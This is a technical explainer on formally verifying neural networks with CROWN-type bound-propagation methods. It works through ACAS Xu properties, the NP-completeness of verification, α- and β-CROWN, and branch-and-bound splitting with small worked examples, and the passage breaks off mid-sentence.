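# Formal verification of neural networks with output constraints: how CROWN-type verifiers are strengthened and benchmarked

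## What a neural network verifier is asked to prove

Formal verification of a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given set. A program that searches for such a proof is called a verifier. Testing cannot provide this proof, because the inputs are usually real numbers and any finite set of tests leaves gaps between them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used an early test case, prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these did not prove that it would behave correctly in every encounter.

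Verifiers of the CROWN family work by bound propagation. They compute guaranteed linear bounds through the network layer by layer, and where the bounds are too loose, they split the problem into smaller ones. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a current account of the family's main tool, α,β-CROWN, and calls it state of the art, though some of the paper's authors help to build the tool. Stronger evidence comes from Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), who have a rival tool. In *Out of the Shadows*, they report results from the 2024 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. On all eight benchmarks they chose, α,β-CROWN solved at least as many problems as any other tool in the comparison.

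One way to strengthen such a verifier is to assume that the output is unsafe, the opposite of what one wants to prove, and work out what this implies for the earlier layers. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) built this idea into α,β-CROWN in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*. Why the assumption is allowed and when it helps depend on the exact form of the problem.

### Network, input region, property

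A feed-forward ReLU network alternates two operations. Write a₀ for the input x. Layer i first computes weighted sums,

zᵢ = Wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ,

with a fixed weight matrix Wᵢ and bias vector bᵢ, and then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) to each entry separately:

aᵢ = max(0, zᵢ).

The last layer has no ReLU, so its sums are the network's outputs y. Each entry of zᵢ is the input to one neuron. A neuron is active and outputs its input unchanged if that input is positive, and is inactive and outputs 0 if it is negative. If the state of every neuron were known, the network would reduce to a single linear function plus a constant. Verification is difficult because these states are not known in advance.

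The input region is the set of inputs that the guarantee must cover. It is usually a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input. The property is the condition that the outputs must meet for every input in the region, and the unsafe set contains the outputs that violate it.

A classifier of handwritten digits might have 784 inputs, one per pixel, and ten outputs, one score per digit, and choose the digit with the highest score. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at a point if it gives the same label to every input whose coordinates all lie within δ of that point. For an image correctly labeled as a 7, the input region is therefore a box of width 2δ centered on the image, and the verifier must prove that y₇, the score for 7, exceeds the other nine scores everywhere in the box. The proof covers only inputs in that box. Larger boxes can take much longer to verify.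 At one test point on an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues proved robustness in 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 but needed about four hours for δ = 0.1. They also tried to prove global robustness, which covers all inputs at once and requires two copies of the network side by side, but managed it only on small networks.

The collision avoidance properties are for ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. The five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The network chooses the advisory with the *lowest* score. The third property on Katz and colleagues' list concerns an intruder straight ahead and closing. Its input region is a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06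 radians of dead ahead, an intruder heading of at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. The property is that clear of conflict does not have the lowest score. Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks to which it applies, in just under eight hours altogether.

A verifier checks whether a network satisfies a property, but not whether the property is correct. The second property on the list was that for a distant and much slower intruder, clear of conflict would never be the worst advisory. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, and this behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the mistake was in the property.

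### The canonical form

Verifiers bring all these properties into one shape. Li and colleagues state it as the task of proving

f(x) > 0 for every x in the input region X,

where X is a box and f has a single number as its value. Equivalently, the minimum of f over X is above 0. For the image of a 7 and the rival label 3, f(x) is the margin y₇ − y₃. Since the margin is a weighted sum of outputs, one can fold the subtraction into the last layer's weights and get a network with one output, whose sign decides the matter. Full robustness asks for nine such margins to be positive. An input in X with f(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample. (This counts a tie as unsafe, which errs on the side of caution.)

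This form covers more properties than it seems to. Control engineers prove that a system is stable by finding an energy-like function V that decreases at every step unless the system is at its resting point. The condition that V now minus V one step later is above 0 also has this form, even if V and the controller are themselves neural networks. The input region can also consist of several boxes, since one can prove the property on each box separately. For example, the sixth ACAS Xu property allows the intruder anywhere except roughly ahead, which leaves two separate ranges of angle.

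### Proved, refuted or undecided

α,β-CROWN gives one of three answers: verified, falsified or unknown. "Verified" means that it has found a guaranteed lower bound on f that is above 0, either on the whole region or on every piece of it after splitting. "Falsified" means that it has found an actual counterexample. The search for one typically comes first, since it is cheap: the program starts from many candidate inputs, follows the gradient towards smaller f, and moves each candidate back into the region when it strays. "Unknown" means that the time ran out with neither.

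Anybody can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof has no such quick check, so the user has to trust that the verifier is right.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every instance (one network, one property, one time limit). A single pass of bound propagation is sound but not complete. Suppose the true minimum of f is 0.3 and the computed lower bound is −0.1. The bound is correct, but it doesn't show whether f can be negative. Splitting the region tightens the bounds on each piece, which can make a bounding method complete.

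Katz and colleagues prove that the Reluplex procedure is sound and complete, but their implementation guarantees neither in practice. It timed out on four of the 45 networks for the first property, and on the only network they tried for the seventh. They also say that it uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

### Why the exact problem is hard

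The problem is easy once the state of every neuron is fixed, because the network is then linear and a linear program can decide whether any input in the region leads to an unsafe output. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is about 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfying given linear constraints produces an output that also satisfies given linear constraints. They argued from this that no method can avoid this kind of growth in general unless P = NP.

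Their proof translates 3-SAT, the standard problem of satisfying a list of clauses like "p or q or not r", into a network. Each variable becomes an input that is 0 or 1, and negation is 1 − x. A clause with the literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if none is. The network adds these values up over all the clauses. With n clauses the sum can reach n only if some assignment satisfies them all, so a fast verifier would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

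The proof as first published has a gap. Network inputs are real numbers, so the proof has to force them to be near 0 or 1. It does this by computing max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε, but x = ½ gives 0 and so passes. (Requiring |x − ½| = ½ instead would work, and two ReLU neurons can compute |x − ½|.) *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) fixes the construction, so the theorem stands. It also supplies a bound on the size of the witness, which the original proof lacked. The bound matters because one cannot quickly check an input that takes an enormous number of digits to write down. An earlier version of that work, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), shows that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with one layer and simple specifications. Koller and colleagues note that the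 general problem, which is not limited to ReLU networks, is undecidable.

The NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. If one does, the counterexample itself is a short proof. There is no known general way to give a short proof that none exists, so proving safety may require checking exponentially many cases.

In practice, the search is often far smaller than the worst case of 2³⁰⁰. In the ACAS Xu runs, splitting on about 10% of the neurons frequently fixed the states of all the others. The first property still took about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours over the 41 networks that Reluplex finished.

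### Two meanings of "output constraint"

The literature uses "output constraint" for two nearly opposite things, sometimes in connection with the same tool. In the Python interface that Li and colleagues describe, the user enters the condition to prove in a field called output constraints. Kotha and colleagues use the phrase for the negation of that condition, f(x) ≤ 0, which the verifier assumes while searching for a proof. The term is best kept for the second meaning, because assuming the negation is what strengthens a verifier, and the condition to prove is already called the property.

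The assumption is legitimate for the same reason as any proof by contradiction. Instead of minimising f over all of X, the verifier minimises it over

{ x in X : f(x) ≤ 0 },

the set of counterexamples. If the property is false, every counterexample belongs to this set by definition, so the assumption cannot hide one. If the property is true, the set is empty, and by convention the minimum over an empty set is +∞. So a verifier that shows the set to be empty has proved the property.

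To prove that f(x) = 3 − x is positive on the region from 0 to 2, a verifier can assume the opposite, f(x) ≤ 0. Then x must be at least 3, which is outside the region, so the proof is done. On the region from 0 to 4, the same assumption gives no contradiction, but it narrows the search to x from 3 to 4, a quarter of the region.

Forward verification, which bounds the outputs from constraints on the inputs alone, cannot use this information. In a deep network, the assumption can also narrow the ranges of neurons in the inner layers, which tightens the bounds. Bounds computed under the assumption are guaranteed only for counterexamples, not for every input in the region. Koller and colleagues have a refinement method that repeatedly shrinks the input region while keeping all the unsafe inputs inside it, and they likewise note that it no longer encloses, in general, the full set of outputs.

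### All of these, or any of these

How much the assumption helps depends on the shape of the unsafe set. Kotha and colleagues write this set as a conjunction of linear inequalities, Hy + d ≤ 0, all of which must hold, so it is a convex polytope. Other unsafe sets are disjunctions, where satisfying any one of several inequalities is enough. Because the unsafe set is the negation of the property, a property that joins its conditions with "and" has an unsafe set that joins their negations with "or", and vice versa. The ACAS Xu list includes unsafe sets of both kinds, as well as mixtures.

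| ACAS Xu property | Condition to prove | Unsafe set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | One inequality |
| 3 | Clear of conflict is not lowest | Four inequalities together: it is no higher than each of the others |
| 5 | Strong right is lowest | Any of four inequalities: some other score is lower |
| 7 | Neither strong turn is lowest | Either of two conjunctions, one for each strong turn |
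| 8 | Clear of conflict or weak left is lowest | Any of three conjunctions: one of the other scores is below both |

Assuming that the output is unsafe helps most when the unsafe set is a conjunction of constraints. For example, the property "x > 0 or ½ − x > 0" is true everywhere on the region from −1 to 1. A forward verifier that bounds the two expressions separately gets minimum values of −1 and −½, and neither bound proves the property until the verifier splits the region, say at x = ¼. If the verifier instead assumes the unsafe set, x ≤ 0 and x ≥ ½, the two inequalities contradict each other and no split is necessary. Kotha and colleagues make a similar observation about an object detection network with 167,000 neurons, whose counterexamples satisfy a conjunction of constraints and so give the verifier a strong assumption.

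Conditional properties are often disjunctions as well. "If the state is within distance 1 of the origin, then g(x) ≤ 0" becomes "the distance is above 1, or g(x) ≤ 0", so a counterexample must be within distance 1 of the origin and have g(x) > 0.

For local robustness, by contrast, the unsafe set is a union. If the correct digit is 7, an output is unsafe when any of the other nine digits scores at least as high as 7, so the unsafe set is a union of nine half-spaces. The convex hull of any two of them is the whole output space, so no useful linear inequality holds on the entire union, and a method built on linear constraints cannot assume it directly. The obvious alternative is to take the rival digits one at a time, assuming only the inequality for that rival, which requires up to nine separate computations.

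## How CROWN computes bounds on a network's output

A verifier must be able to bound a network's outputs from its inputs alone before it can benefit from assuming an unsafe output. CROWN computes these bounds by propagating linear functions through the network. A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to work through the whole calculation by hand and see that the bounds can be too loose.

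Each of the inputs x₁ and x₂ ranges from −1 to 1. The neurons receive

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂,

and the output is

f = 2.5 − max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂).

The property to prove, f > 0 on the whole box, is true. If both neurons are active, their outputs add up to z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is active, it outputs x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, again at most 2. So f is at least 0.5, and it equals 0.5 everywhere on the edge x₁ = 1. This argument checks every combination of neuron states, which is infeasible with hundreds of neurons.

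### Interval bounds

The simplest alternative is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper limit for every quantity, layer by layer. To get the lower limit of a weighted sum, IBP multiplies each positive weight by the lower limit of its input and each negative weight by the upper limit, then adds the products. In the example, z₁ and z₂ both range from −2 to 2. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends gives the range of each neuron's output, 0 to 2. The network's output is then at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5 and at most 2.5.

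The lower bound is correct but too low to prove anything. It is calculated as if both neurons could output 2 at once, but z₁ reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1) and z₂ only at (1, −1). Intervals give the range of each neuron's output but not which inputs produce each value, so the worst cases of different neurons are added together even when they can't occur together. In a deep network, this can happen at every layer. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, point out that IBP extends easily to any architecture but that its bounds can be very loose.

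### Two lines around a ReLU

To keep track of shared inputs, a verifier can bound each neuron by linear functions instead of numbers. The weighted sums are linear already, so only the ReLUs stand in the way. Let ℓ and u be the lower and upper bounds on a neuron's input z, and a its output. If ℓ ≥ 0, then a = z, and if u ≤ 0, then a = 0, so in both cases the neuron is linear and nothing is lost. An unstable neuron, with ℓ < 0 < u, needs a relaxation. The standard one consists of three inequalities:

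a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

The last is the line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (ℓ, 0) and (u, u). The three enclose a triangle of area u|ℓ|/2, which gives the triangle relaxation its name. This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. A linear programming (LP) solver can impose all three constraints on every neuron at once and find the exact minimum of f under them. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the bounds as relatively tight, but says the solvers need a lot of computation on large networks and are hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs).

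CROWN keeps the upper line and replaces the two lower inequalities with a single one,

a ≥ αz, for some slope α between 0 and 1.

This holds for any such α, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The slopes 0 and 1 give the two lower sides of the triangle. A single line is a somewhat looser bound than the maximum of these two, but unlike the maximum, it is linear, so it can replace the neuron in a longer formula.

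*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CROWN, sets the lower line's slope α to 1 when u ≥ |ℓ| and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between that line and the ReLU. With ℓ = −1 and u = 3, the area is 0.5 for slope 1 and 4.5 for slope 0. The earlier Fast-Lin method always drew the lower line parallel to the upper one, here with slope 0.75, which gives an area of 1.5.

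To measure the effect of this small change, Zhang and colleagues took 100 test images per network and searched for the largest box around each image on which a method could still prove that the network does not assign a particular wrong label, chosen at random. On a four-layer network for handwritten digits, the average half-width of the box rose from 0.00823 with Fast-Lin to 0.00997 with CROWN, or 21%. On a seven-layer network for the small color photographs in CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169, or 26%. CROWN took roughly twice as long.

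### From the output back to the input

CROWN starts at the output, where f is an exact linear function of the last hidden layer, and works towards the input. Suppose that at some layer it has reached

f ≥ Σ wⱼaⱼ + c,

where aⱼ is the output of neuron j and c a constant. The next step replaces each aⱼ with a line in zⱼ, and the sign of the weight decides which line. With a positive weight, the sum is smallest when aⱼ is small, so the lower line applies:

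wⱼaⱼ ≥ wⱼαⱼzⱼ if wⱼ ≥ 0.

With a negative weight, the sum is smallest when aⱼ is large, so the upper line applies:

wⱼaⱼ ≥ wⱼuⱼ(zⱼ − ℓⱼ)/(uⱼ − ℓⱼ) if wⱼ < 0.

The bound is now linear in the zⱼ. Each zⱼ is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so substituting those sums gives a bound of the same form one layer earlier, without loosening it further. This procedure, called back-substitution, repeats until the bound depends only on the inputs.

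In the example, both neurons have ℓ = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Both have weight −1, so both take the upper line:

f ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − (z₁ + z₂)/2 = 0.5 − x₁.

The input x₂ has cancelled out. IBP could not find this cancellation, because it had already turned z₁ and z₂ into separate ranges.

The last step is to minimise a linear function over a box, which needs no solver. Each input with a positive coefficient takes its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient its upper limit. If the box has half-width δ around a point x₀ and the linear bound is g·x + d, the minimum is

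g·x₀ + d − δ Σ|gₖ|.

Zhang and colleagues give similar formulas for input regions of other shapes. For a round ball of radius δ, the length of the vector g replaces the sum of absolute values.

The minimum of 0.5 − x₁ is −0.5, at x₁ = 1. This CROWN bound is one unit tighter than the interval bound of −1.5, but still one unit below the true minimum of 0.5. The remaining gap comes from the upper lines. At the point (1, 0), for example, both neurons receive 1 and output 1, but the line allows 1.5 for each. The property is true, but CROWN cannot prove it. CROWN has not found a counterexample either, since f at (1, 0) is 0.5, so the answer at this stage is "unknown".

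### A forward task with a backward computation

Forward verification can compute bounds in either direction through the network. The CROWN computation described above runs from the last layer to the first, which Xu, Shi and colleagues call backward mode. In their forward mode, the program starts at the inputs, gives every neuron a pair of linear bounds in terms of the inputs, and uses these to build the next layer's bounds.

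The two modes agree on the small example, where forward mode also gives 0.5 − x₁. They can differ when a neuron affects the output along several paths. Suppose two later quantities are s = a₁ + a₂ and t = a₁, and the output is s − t, which equals a₂. Backward mode first adds up the coefficients of a₁, gets zero, and so does not relax that neuron. Forward mode has already substituted a lower line for a₁ into s and an upper line for a₁ into t, and the gap between the two lines remains in the result.

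The two modes also differ in the size of their formulas. Forward mode stores one coefficient per input for every neuron, while backward mode stores one coefficient per neuron for every output. Backward mode therefore suits a network with thousands of input pixels and a single output f. The documentation of auto_LiRPA, the library that computes the bounds inside α,β-CROWN, lists both modes and combinations of them.

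### Why every inner layer needs bounds first

The upper line depends on ℓ and u, so the verifier needs bounds on the inputs of a layer's neurons, called intermediate bounds, before back-substitution can pass through that layer. In the first hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives these bounds exactly, because each neuron's input is a single weighted sum of the network's inputs, which range over a box. For a later layer, CROWN treats each neuron's input as if it were the network's output and runs the same backward computation from there. Each layer's bounds, including the final bounds on f, therefore depend on the bounds for all earlier layers.

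Loose intermediate bounds make ReLU relaxations looser and can introduce relaxations that aren't needed. Suppose that f in the example were the input of another ReLU instead of the network's output. Its true range is 0.5 to 2.5, so this neuron would always be active and need no relaxation. With the interval bounds, −1.5 and 2.5, the verifier would treat it as unstable, and the upper line of its relaxation would lie as much as 0.94 above the ReLU (the largest gap, at z = 0, is u|ℓ|/(u − ℓ)). With CROWN's lower bound of −0.5, the verifier would still treat the neuron as unstable, but the largest gap would shrink to 0.42.

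Bounds this tight take a lot of computation. Li and colleagues say one backward pass takes a comparable amount to an ordinary gradient computation, but a deep network needs a pass for every inner neuron whose bounds matter, not only for f. Zhang and colleagues give the total for m layers of n neurons as order m²n³. Each layer's bounds require a pass through all the layers before it, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the work. Even so, in 2018 Zhang and colleagues could certify a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

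To save computation, the C++ program described in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) first runs interval arithmetic through the whole network. Neurons that this pass shows to be stable need no relaxation, and the program computes CROWN bounds for inner layers only when a backward pass needs them. It also offers a variant, CROWN-IBP, which takes all the intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic and runs a single backward pass from the output. This variant needs less computation but gives looser bounds, for the reason illustrated by the extra ReLU above.

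### Other activations and architectures

Back-substitution works for any operation that can be bounded above and below by linear functions on a given range, not only for the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues derived such bounds for the S-shaped functions sigmoid, tanh and arctan, which curve upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right. In the table, a chord is the straight line between the two ends of the graph over the range. For a product of two varying quantities p and q, Li and colleagues use the McCormick inequalities. For example, (p − ℓₚ)(q − ℓ_q) is never negative because p ≥ ℓₚ and q ≥ ℓ_q, and multiplying it out gives the lower bound on pq.

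| Operation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable ReLU | Line of slope α through zero | Chord |
| Sigmoid or tanh, range above zero | Chord | Any tangent within the range |
| Sigmoid or tanh, range below zero | Any tangent within the range | Chord |
| Sigmoid or tanh, range across zero | Line from the right end that touches the curve left of zero | Line from the left end that touches the curve right of zero |
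| Product pq | ℓ_q p + ℓₚ q − ℓₚℓ_q | ℓ_q p + uₚ q − uₚℓ_q |

If the touching point in the fourth row would lie outside the range, CROWN uses the chord instead of the line. Zhang and colleagues found that certifying networks with these curved activations took only about 20% longer than certifying ReLU networks.

Early programs of this type each handled one architecture, and developers had to derive the bounds by hand for every new one. Xu, Shi and colleagues removed that restriction with auto_LiRPA, a library that works on any computation graph, the network of elementary operations that a program like PyTorch records when it evaluates a model. In some architectures, such as residual networks with their shortcut connections, a layer's output feeds several branches. The library then adds up the coefficients from all the operations that use this output before moving one step further back. Xu,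 Shi and colleagues also applied it to the image architectures DenseNet and ResNeXt and to Transformers, the architecture behind language models.

For current versions, Li and colleagues list the following operations as supported in α,β-CROWN:

- the activations ReLU, hard tanh, tanh, sigmoid and GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU)
- arithmetic including products and quotients, exponentials, logarithms, roots and trigonometric functions
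- matrix multiplication, two-dimensional convolutions and their transposes
- maximum, minimum, sums, means and softmax

These cover feed-forward, convolutional and residual networks as well as Transformers. The project's changelog, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms' *auto_LiRPA* page, also lists LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. The December 2025 update extended the bounds on a network's derivatives to more activations, including tanh and sigmoid. Control engineers need such derivatives to prove stability in continuous time.

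Users can add a missing operation, but they must program its bounds themselves, according to auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* page. The soundness of the proof then also depends on their code. Speed can vary with how supported parts are combined. MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, documents two settings for convolutions in its interface to α,β-CROWN: an efficient default that may not handle all architectures, and a slower one that handles more. A supported operation has sound bounds, but they may be loose. Softmax, for example, combines exponentials with a division, and each nonlinear step that the verifier relaxes separately adds its own error.

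### Choosing the slopes

In the example, α played no part in the lower bound, because both neurons had negative weights and took the upper line. For the upper bound on f the lines swap roles:

f ≤ 2.5 − α₁z₁ − α₂z₂.

Since u = |ℓ| = 2, Zhang and colleagues' rule sets both slopes to 1. The bound becomes 2.5 − 2x₁, which reaches 4.5 at x₁ = −1 and is therefore looser than the 2.5 from IBP. With both slopes at 0, the bound is 2.5, which is exact. A rule that considers each neuron separately cannot reliably pick the slopes that give the tightest bound on the output. Li and colleagues describe backward propagation as much tighter than IBP, but this is only a rule of thumb. Since both bounds are sound, a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter one.

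Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore treated the slopes as variables to optimise, a method now called α-CROWN. If L(x, α) is the linear lower bound that back-substitution produces with slopes α, the task is

maximise over α the minimum over x in X of L(x, α), with every slope between 0 and 1.

(Their equation prints a minimum over α, but it should be a maximum, because the tightest lower bound is the largest one. LeCates and Wu state it correctly.) The inner minimum has the closed formula given above, so the program can differentiate it with respect to α and improve the slopes by projected gradient ascent. It moves the slopes a small step in the direction that raises the bound, then resets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. For an upper bound, the steps lower the bound instead. In the example, starting from slopes of 1 and taking plain gradient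 steps of size 0.5, the upper bound on f falls from 4.5 to 3.5 and then to 2.5, where it stays.

In a deep network, the search is not guaranteed to find the best slopes. The bounds are still sound, because any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop the search at any step. Each step repeats the backward pass, which adds to the running time.

*Fast and Complete* replaced the LP solver with α-CROWN in a verifier that splits neurons into their active and inactive cases. The old and new verifiers each had one hour to prove that small changes to a CIFAR-10 image could not produce a given wrong label, and both used the same basic rule for choosing which neuron to split. On the easiest set, the average time fell from 522.5 to 11.9 seconds, although the average number of branches rose from 585 to 2,589. On the deepest network, the share of timeouts fell from 54% to 1.6%.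 The speedup on the easiest set therefore came from computing bounds quickly and in bulk on a GPU. Some of the extra branches may be due to splitting hundreds of subproblems at a time.

Two programs that run α-CROWN with the same settings can return different bounds. LeCates and Wu ran Luna and auto_LiRPA for 20 steps each on 11 benchmarks from the 2025 competition. Luna's bounds were tighter on five benchmarks, looser on two and equal on four. Most of the differences were small. On the ACAS Xu networks, for example, the average distance between lower and upper bound was 867 for Luna and 883 for auto_LiRPA. Luna was also faster on all 11 benchmarks, but on the quickest ones, auto_LiRPA took about five seconds and Luna half a second, a difference that looks like the fixed time needed to start a Python program. The comparison used only CPUs, so it does not show which program is faster on a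 GPU.

LeCates and Wu note that the auto_LiRPA library computes the bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two tools in the last two competitions. Agreement between these tools is weaker confirmation of a result than agreement between independent programs, because an error in the shared library could affect both.

### The linear program behind the slopes

The slopes have a second meaning, which explains how good α-CROWN can get. Every linear program has a dual, a second problem that looks for the best lower bound one can obtain by adding up the constraints with non-negative weights, called multipliers. Take a neuron whose output a enters the bound with weight w > 0. The triangle relaxation contains a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. Multiplying the first by μ and the second by ν and adding them gives

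(μ + ν)a ≥ νz.

The multipliers on a ≥ z and a ≥ 0 must add up to w to give a bound on wa. If ν is the multiplier on a ≥ z and α = ν/w, the inequality becomes wa ≥ wαz, which is CROWN's lower line. So α is the fraction of w assigned to a ≥ z, and the rest is assigned to a ≥ 0.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues credit Salman and colleagues (2019) with the general result that, for the same intermediate bounds, the best slopes give the same value as the linear program. α-CROWN can still give a tighter bound than an LP solver, because its intermediate bounds depend on the slopes in earlier layers and the same gradient steps can tighten them too. The solver must hold the intermediate bounds fixed, because the problem stops being linear if ℓ and u vary. In an illustration from *Fast and Complete*, the linear program initially gives a much tighter bound than CROWN with its default slopes, but α-CROWN overtakes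 it as the optimisation proceeds. A new linear program built on the improved intermediate bounds then gives a slightly tighter bound than α-CROWN, which suggests that the gradient steps had stopped a little short of the best slopes.

None of these methods improves the bound in the example. The linear program also returns −0.5, because the triangles allow both neurons to output 1.5 at the point (1, 0). Tightening the intermediate bounds can't help because −2 and 2 are already exact, and optimizing the slopes can't help because the lower bound doesn't depend on them. To prove that f is positive, a verifier has to split the problem or add constraints.

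## Splitting the problem and adding cuts

CROWN can't improve its bound of −0.5 on the example network while it treats the whole box at once. Branch and bound divides the problem into subproblems and bounds each one separately. The verifier keeps a list of unproved subproblems. It takes one (in practice a large batch), splits it in two and computes a lower bound on f for each half. If the bound is above 0, that half is finished. Otherwise it goes back on the list. When the list is empty, the verifier has proved the property.

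### Halving the input box

In the example, the verifier can halve the range of x₁. On the half from −1 to 0, both neurons receive values between −2 and 1, so the upper line of their relaxation drops from z/2 + 1 to (z + 2)/3. Back-substitution then gives

f ≥ 2.5 − (z₁ + 2)/3 − (z₂ + 2)/3 = 7/6 − 2x₁/3,

which is at least 7/6 on this half. The other half needs one more split.

| Range of x₁ | Range of z₁ and z₂ | CROWN bound | Its minimum | Result |
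|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 | Split |
| −1 to 0 | −2 to 1 | 7/6 − 2x₁/3 | 7/6 | Proved |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 7/6 − 4x₁/3 | −1/6 | Split |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1.5 | 1.3 − 1.2x₁ | 0.7 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 | 1.7 − 1.6x₁ | 0.1 | Proved |

The proof takes five bound computations. Halving x₂ first would have been worse, because both halves would get a bound of −1/6 and need further splits.

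Input splits work well when there are few inputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) say in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* that the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, require input splits. For an image of 784 pixels, halving every pixel's range once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, so verifiers of image classifiers split neurons instead.

### Splitting a neuron

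A neuron split divides a subproblem into two, one where an unstable neuron has input z ≥ 0 and one where it has z ≤ 0. The neuron is linear in each, so it needs no relaxation.

In the example, the half with z₁ ≤ 0 has the bound 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2, which is at least 0.5. The half with z₁ ≥ 0 has the bound 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which still falls to −0.5. Splitting the second neuron within that half leaves no relaxation, and both pieces get the exact value 0.5. This proof also takes five bound computations.

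All these bounds are minima over the entire box, although the half with z₁ ≥ 0 covers only part of it. This doesn't lower the bounds in the example, because each minimum lies at a corner that satisfies the splits. In other networks, it can make the bound much too low.

### A multiplier in place of a solver

Take a different network with the same first neuron, z₁ = x₁ + x₂, and suppose that back-substitution in the half with z₁ ≥ 0 ends at

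f ≥ 1.5 + x₁ + 2x₂.

Over the box, the minimum is −1.5, at the corner (−1, −1). But z₁ is −2 at this corner, so the corner isn't part of the subproblem. A linear programming solver can impose z₁ ≥ 0 as a constraint, but it is slow. β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, subtracts βz₁ from the bound instead, where the multiplier β is any number that isn't negative:

f ≥ 1.5 + x₁ + 2x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂).

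The bound is still valid in the subproblem, because subtracting βz₁ can only lower the right-hand side when z₁ ≥ 0. With β = 1, the bound becomes 1.5 + x₂, which is at least 0.5, and this proves the property. For a split with z₁ ≤ 0, the method adds βz₁ instead.

In a deeper network, when back-substitution reaches the split neuron, the program adds −β or +β to the coefficient of that neuron's input, where β is the multiplier, and continues towards the network's inputs as before. For fixed multipliers, the running time therefore grows with network size just as CROWN's does. The program then improves the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient ascent, resetting any negative multiplier to 0. As with the slopes, it can stop at any step. Wang and colleagues prove that with the best α and β, and with the intermediate bounds held fixed, the result equals the optimum of the linear program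 with the split constraints.

The multipliers also expose splits that contradict each other. Suppose that the example had a third neuron with input z₃ = −x₁ − 0.5. All three neurons can't be active together, because the first two then require x₁ ≥ 0 and the third requires x₁ ≤ −0.5. With multipliers β, β and 2β, the program subtracts

β(z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃) = −β,

so the bound rises by β. It can rise without limit, which shows that the subproblem is empty. Plain CROWN can't detect this, and Wang and colleagues point out that combining it with neuron splits does not give a complete verifier unless a solver checks for such cases.

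The best comparison for measuring what the multipliers contribute is with *Fast and Complete*, the earlier verifier that split neurons but did not use the split constraints when computing bounds. On 100 properties of one CIFAR-10 network, with a one-hour limit for each, the average time fell from 695 to 226 seconds and timeouts fell from 17% to 6%. Wang and colleagues took the older figures from the earlier publication, so some of the speedup may come from hardware.

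### Choosing which neuron to split

The 226-second average is for a selection rule called BaBSR, which quickly estimates how much splitting each unstable neuron would raise the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses these estimates only to shortlist candidates, then computes bounds for each one and picks the one with the largest actual improvement. In the same test, FSB reduced the average time to 118 seconds, halved timeouts to 3%, and lowered the average number of subproblems from about 510,000 to 208,000.

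For activations other than ReLU, the verifier also has to choose where to split. A ReLU has one sensible split point, 0, and is linear on both sides of it. A sigmoid or sine stays curved after any split, so each split only narrows the gap between its upper and lower lines, and the same neuron may need several. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, present a method for this case, GenBaB. For an activation whose input ranges from ℓ to u, it looks for the split point p that minimises

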